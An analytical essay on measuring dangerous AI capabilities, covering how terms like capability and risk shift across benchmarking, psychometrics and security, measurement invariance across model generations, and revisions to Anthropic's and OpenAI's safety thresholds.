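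A test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a high enough score should trigger safeguards automatically, but a low score should never be enough on its own to clear the model. Clearing it takes judgement about how well testers elicited its abilities, other routes to harm, and the safeguards already in place. Developers could make that judgement easier to check by publishing in advance which results would change their minds and by giving outside experts the unpublished evidence. According to the review of Mythos 5.1, SecureBio has already done an assessment of this kind for one of Anthropic's risk reports, so the arrangement is practical.

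## Whether the combined concepts stay stable

A developer's promise to add safeguards once a model becomes "highly capable" binds the developer only as long as that term keeps its meaning. The meaning can shift when a benchmark team passes a result to a security analyst, when evaluators run an old test on new models, or when a company rewrites its policy.

### Five words in three fields

The table gives the usual meanings, though writers within each field vary.

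| Word | Benchmarking | Psychometrics | Security analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Average success on a set of tasks | A trait inferred from a pattern of successes | What an attacker can achieve with certain skills, tools and money |
| Difficulty | How many models fail the task | The ability at which half of attempts succeed | What an attack costs in time, money and exposure |
| Reliability | How regularly a model succeeds | How consistent the scores are | How dependably a tool or defence works |
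| Validity | Whether the scorer is correct and the test data are new to the model | Whether evidence supports the reading of the score | Whether an attack would work on a real system |
| Risk | Expected error on new data | The cost of a wrong decision based on a score | The likelihood and severity of harm |

A model that fails a task on every run gets perfectly consistent scores, which a psychometrician would call reliable, even though the model is useless to anyone who needs the task done.

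"Risk" can even reverse its meaning. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the quantity that a benchmark score estimates as a model's expected error,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where f(X) is the model's answer to a randomly drawn question X, Y is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart the two are. Machine learning textbooks call this quantity the model's risk. On a test of hazardous knowledge, a model with lower risk in this sense makes fewer mistakes about toxins, which increases the risk that worries a security analyst.

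The meanings of "capability" are closer together, so they are easier to confuse. The following argument confuses two of them, so its conclusion can be false even when both premises are true: the model has low cyber capability; attackers with low capability pose little threat; therefore an attacker who relies on this model poses little threat. In the first premise, "capability" means average success on tasks the evaluator chose, but in the second it means what attackers can do to targets they choose. Suppose a benchmark covers ten kinds of vulnerability in equal numbers. Model A exploits 40% of each kind and scores 40%. Model B exploits every vulnerability of one kind and none of the other nine, so it scores 10%. A criminal who can scan the internet for companies with that one kind of vulnerability will get in every time with Model B, but only 40% of the time with Model A. Replacing the average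 with a single IRT ability wouldn't help, since it would also rank Model B below Model A.

In psychology, the *jingle fallacy* is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the *jangle fallacy* is assuming that they differ because their names do. Benchmark labels can lead to both mistakes. Desai and colleagues found weak correlations between safety tests with the same label and strong correlations between capability tests with different labels. Correlations alone can't show which mistake someone has made. As Desai and colleagues point out, two reasoning benchmarks may correlate weakly because one is bad, or because they rest on different but equally legitimate ideas of reasoning. Definitions would help, but *Measuring what Matters* found that they were often missing or contested in the benchmarks it reviewed.

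The names of policy thresholds have the same problem. Google's framework calls for added safeguards at its "Critical Capability Levels". OpenAI already requires safeguards at "High", the lower of its two levels, which covers capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. Its higher level, "Critical", covers capabilities that could introduce unprecedented new pathways to such harm. Google's "critical" may therefore be closer to OpenAI's "High". Conversely, the names of Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry sound unrelated, but both levels seem mainly to cover help with known kinds of weapon.

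### When newer models take an old test

In Burden's example, a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read. The test may work well for people, but it doesn't measure the dog's intelligence. Comparing scores between groups requires *measurement invariance*, which means that the test measures the same thing on the same scale in each group.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) explains the idea for personality questionnaires. In the usual statistical model, a test-taker's score on one item is

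score = τ + λ × trait + noise

where λ is how strongly the item responds to the trait and τ is the score expected when the trait is zero. Strong invariance requires these parameters to be the same in both groups. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only the same λ. With metric invariance alone, a difference between two groups' average scores could come entirely from τ, so it wouldn't show that the groups differ in the trait. The paper finds that invariance fails between people and language models on a personality test.

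In IRT, λ corresponds to an item's discrimination, and τ is related to its difficulty. An item has *differential item functioning* (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of success on it. Suppose that, under the one-parameter formula, the average older model has an ability of 0 and the average newer model has an ability of 1. Task E requires a long calculation, which newer models can do by writing and running a short program.

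| Task | Older models' success | Newer models' success | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 95% | +1 |
| B | 73% | 88% | +1 |
| C | 50% | 73% | +1 |
| D | 27% | 50% | +1 |
| E | 12% | 88% | +4 |

Tasks A to D keep their order, while E goes from the hardest task to one as easy as B. To put both generations on one scale, an analyst needs *anchors*, tasks whose difficulty she assumes hasn't changed. If she uses A to D, she finds that ability rose by 1 unit. If she uses all five tasks, she gets 1.6 units, the average change across the tasks, and A to D seem to have become 0.6 units harder. She would then expect newer models to have an 83% chance of solving another task as hard as C, when the true chance is 73%.

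She can't tell from the scores which tasks to trust, because the scores would be the same if ability had risen by 4 units and tasks A to D had each become 3 units harder. She prefers the simpler explanation because it requires only one task to have changed, and because she knows what the new tool does. If tools had helped with half of the tasks, she couldn't choose between the explanations by counting how many tasks changed, and would have to rely on what she knows about the tools.

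Task E should stay in a dangerous capability evaluation because attackers will have the tool too, although a psychometrician might remove it as unfair to older models. If the calculation was the bottleneck in an attack, the rise from 12% to 88% is the most important result in the table. The evaluator should leave E out of the anchors and report it separately. She can also run the newer models without the tool to find out how much of the change is due to it.

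Test-takers can also serve as anchors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that language models, unlike most people, can answer every item on every test, and uses their shared results to put separately calibrated groups of items on one scale. Evaluators could similarly link an old cyber test to a new one by running some older models on both. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn between tests as a person would, but its developer may have withdrawn it, and a model that fails the whole new test adds almost nothing to the link. Shared tasks, by contrast, become poor anchors if their answers leak into training data, because the unchanged tasks are then easier for newer models only.

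Errors also build up across links. If each link between one generation and the next has an independent standard error of 0.2 units, a comparison across nine links has a standard error of 0.6 units.

### What researchers have tested

It is unclear whether anyone has tested invariance across model generations on a cyber or biology evaluation. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons between developers and between languages. Stewart and colleagues found 13 HarmBench items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar refusal scores behaved differently, but those items test refusal. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares the ranking of items across language versions of a test but does not run a formal DIF analysis. According to the paper, classical DIF methods match groups on ability, which can't be done cleanly when the language itself affects how well models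 perform.

*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares people's answers to a questionnaire with answers that a language model gave while playing different personas. On six of the seven items in each subscale, the model's answers varied much less than a one-parameter formula fitted to people predicts. The paper also compares item difficulties for people and personas, but does not call this a test of DIF. The result is a reason not to use simulated people to calibrate a test for real ones, but evaluators can learn little from it about hazardous skills.

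A DIF study of dangerous capabilities would face two statistical problems. First, the newest models may outscore every older model, leaving no pairs of equal ability to compare. Including small recent models could help, since some match the large models of a year or two earlier. Second, there may be too few models for a reliable test. Suppose a task has become one unit easier, so that newer models solve it 73% of the time and older models of the same ability 50% of the time. With 30 models in each group and one run per model, an evaluator would have only about an even chance of detecting the change. The chance would be lower still if some of the models were related.

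Outsiders often can't attempt such a study because they see only total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack of item-level results worsens validity problems in AI benchmarks. Publishing the questions from a test of hazardous capabilities could do harm, but a DIF analysis needs only a table of successes and failures with a code number for each item. An outside statistician could identify the items that had shifted, and someone with access to the questions could then work out why.

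### Successive editions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets readers track the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Edition | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No separate threshold for AI research |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
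| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains |

Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. In Anthropic's example, effective scaling is 9x in a normal year and 81x in a year at double the pace, because two years of progress happen in one.

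The July 2026 edition also settled that the pace should be compared with the fastest sustained progress made without AI's help. Suppose that was 1 unit a year, and that this year people would have managed only 0.5 without AI but reach 1 with it. AI has doubled this year's progress, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic now says that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of progress that keeps accelerating. Readers can't compare an estimate like the METR figure of about 1.9 that thezvi cites with the threshold until they know which baseline it uses.

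The current definition counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two statements Anthropic later made about the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about the company's direction. But someone who tracked only the system cards would have missed that the threshold had been met. The definition may also change again. *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic was considering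 another update to the policy before the November determination.

Other terms have changed too:

- "AI Safety Level" referred to both models and safeguards until October 2024, and only to safeguards afterwards.
- The same edition turned the threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.
- In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for substantially helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The current table has no such entry. Its nearest equivalent concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic revised that wording in May 2026.

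That entry's fixed baseline should make it more stable. A model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do what would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred leading specialists, and a footnote defines "otherwise" as a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A new model therefore can't fall short merely because last year's model was already nearly as helpful.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the policy's first edition, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it commits Anthropic to delays only in certain competitive situations, such as when the company has a clear lead.

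### Successive editions of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded each category of *risk* as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and OpenAI said it wouldn't release a model above medium risk. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only High and Critical, which are now levels of *capability*. Safeguards could lower a model's grade in the first edition, whereas in the second they can make the model acceptable to release without changing its grade. A "Medium" from 2024 and a "High" from 2026 could therefore describe equally able models. Fortune (2025) also reports that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

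The 2025 edition of the framework removed persuasion, so an old persuasion rating has no newer equivalent. Nuclear and radiological threats, along with autonomous replication, became research topics for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests. thezvi warns in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework's own list of changes is incomplete, so readers have to compare the two editions themselves.

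According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. It had to do so in August 2026, when it thought that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced later that month that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases and a compulsory safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. The ratings for GPT-6.2 that month still used "High" and "Critical".

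Ratings from the same edition are the easiest to compare, but even they can rest on different standards of proof. A table that listed Astra as "Critical" in both August and September would not show that OpenAI had at first only been unable to rule out that level.

A developer could use shared test-takers across editions by rating a few old models under the new wording whenever it changed a threshold, then publishing both the old and new ratings. If every model kept its rating, readers could reasonably treat the change as a clarification. Otherwise, they would know which earlier findings no longer applied. This would take little extra work if the developer still had the evidence from the original tests.

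### One theory or stated translations

Some researchers want a single measurement theory, so that terms keep the same meaning when test results are used to make decisions. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose a profile of each AI agent that draws on IRT, calibration analysis (whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy) and signal detection theory. Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two cases apart from how willing they are to say yes, which could be useful for models that can answer a question but refuse to. A further procedure would use the profiles to decide where to deploy each agent.

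The profile covers dispositions, such as how easily a user can sway an agent, and has no entry for hazardous skills. Adding one would be straightforward, but a theory of the agent alone would still leave out factors such as an alert defender or a company that screens DNA orders. The function that Voudouris and colleagues propose can account for these because it includes properties of the context. It could be the basis of a shared theory if researchers knew which properties mattered, but for most dangerous tasks they don't.

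The alternative is to let each field keep its concepts and to write down the assumption that connects them at every step. Freiesleben and Zezulka express this as

M(F) ∧ A → I

Measurements of a set of models support an inference only when combined with assumptions. Inferring low threat from low capability would require assuming that attackers encounter the ten kinds of vulnerability in equal proportions and can't choose among them. A security analyst will reject this assumption as soon as it is written down.

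In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest putting such statements in a form they call an evaluation contract. It specifies the capability, the outcome measured, how often that outcome could have occurred, the conditions of use, how the data were generated, and what the result is compared with. They use the example of self-driving cars. American companies must report certain crashes to a regulator, which helps the regulator spot problems but doesn't rank the companies. Suppose one company has 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 5 in 1 million. The first has four times as many crashes, but the second's crash rate is 2.5 times as high. Even these rates are comparable only if the cars drove on similar roads. A count of attacks that used a particular AI model would need the same care.

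Stating translations makes documents longer, and a list of assumptions can become a formality that nobody tests. Stating translations is still the better choice for current decisions, because it doesn't depend on a theory that nobody has built yet, and a reader can challenge one assumption without rejecting the rest. A shared theory is more realistic within a narrow area, such as predicting which exploit tasks a model will solve.

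### Whether tests redefine what they measure

Both approaches assume that there is something stable to measure. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that benchmarks can undermine that stability. A benchmark's tasks and scoring reflect a theory of the ability. As developers improve their models on the benchmark, researchers come to treat success on it as the ability itself, and whatever the benchmark left out drops out of the concept. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, under which a measure that becomes a target stops tracking a fixed goal, because in his account the goal also changes. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also argues that benchmarks construct a capability through their task definitions.

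Kalaitzidis's detailed example is a 2026 proposal for AI that learns autonomously. The proposal criticizes current systems for learning almost nothing after deployment, but would test new ones by how many attempts they need to learn a task and how many hours of language they need to reach a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on both tests without learning in the way the proposal describes. He would start from the claimed ability, work out what mechanism it requires, and accept a test only if it distinguishes systems that have the mechanism from those that don't.

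He doesn't discuss hazardous abilities, but something similar could happen to them. Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to score, so "cyber capability" could come to mean skill at solving them, while patience and stealth are ignored. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks a risk only if it is measurable, among other criteria. That is sensible for a policy that depends on tests, but it means the available tests help determine which dangers the framework tracks.

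His demand for the right mechanism is less convincing here. A hospital suffers the same damage whether the attacking model reasoned its way to an exploit or remembered one. The mechanism matters to a security analyst mainly because it affects which other targets the model could attack, and she can investigate that by testing the model on different targets.

Scientists can rightly revise a construct as evidence grows. Early thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed with one another because the liquids expand in different ways. Physicists eventually defined temperature without reference to any liquid, which improved the concept by making it less dependent on the instrument. Burden makes the related point that abstract constructs are legitimate if people share an understanding of them and the tests for them are valid, which includes predicting later results.

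A revision of a dangerous capability threshold deserves more trust if it was prompted by something outside the test, such as a better account of how attackers work, than if its main effect is to keep a model below the threshold. Anthropic's July 2026 revision excluded one way of crossing the threshold as the company was getting closer to it, which could have looked like a way to stay below it. Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold anyway, which is some evidence that it hadn't changed the wording for that reason.
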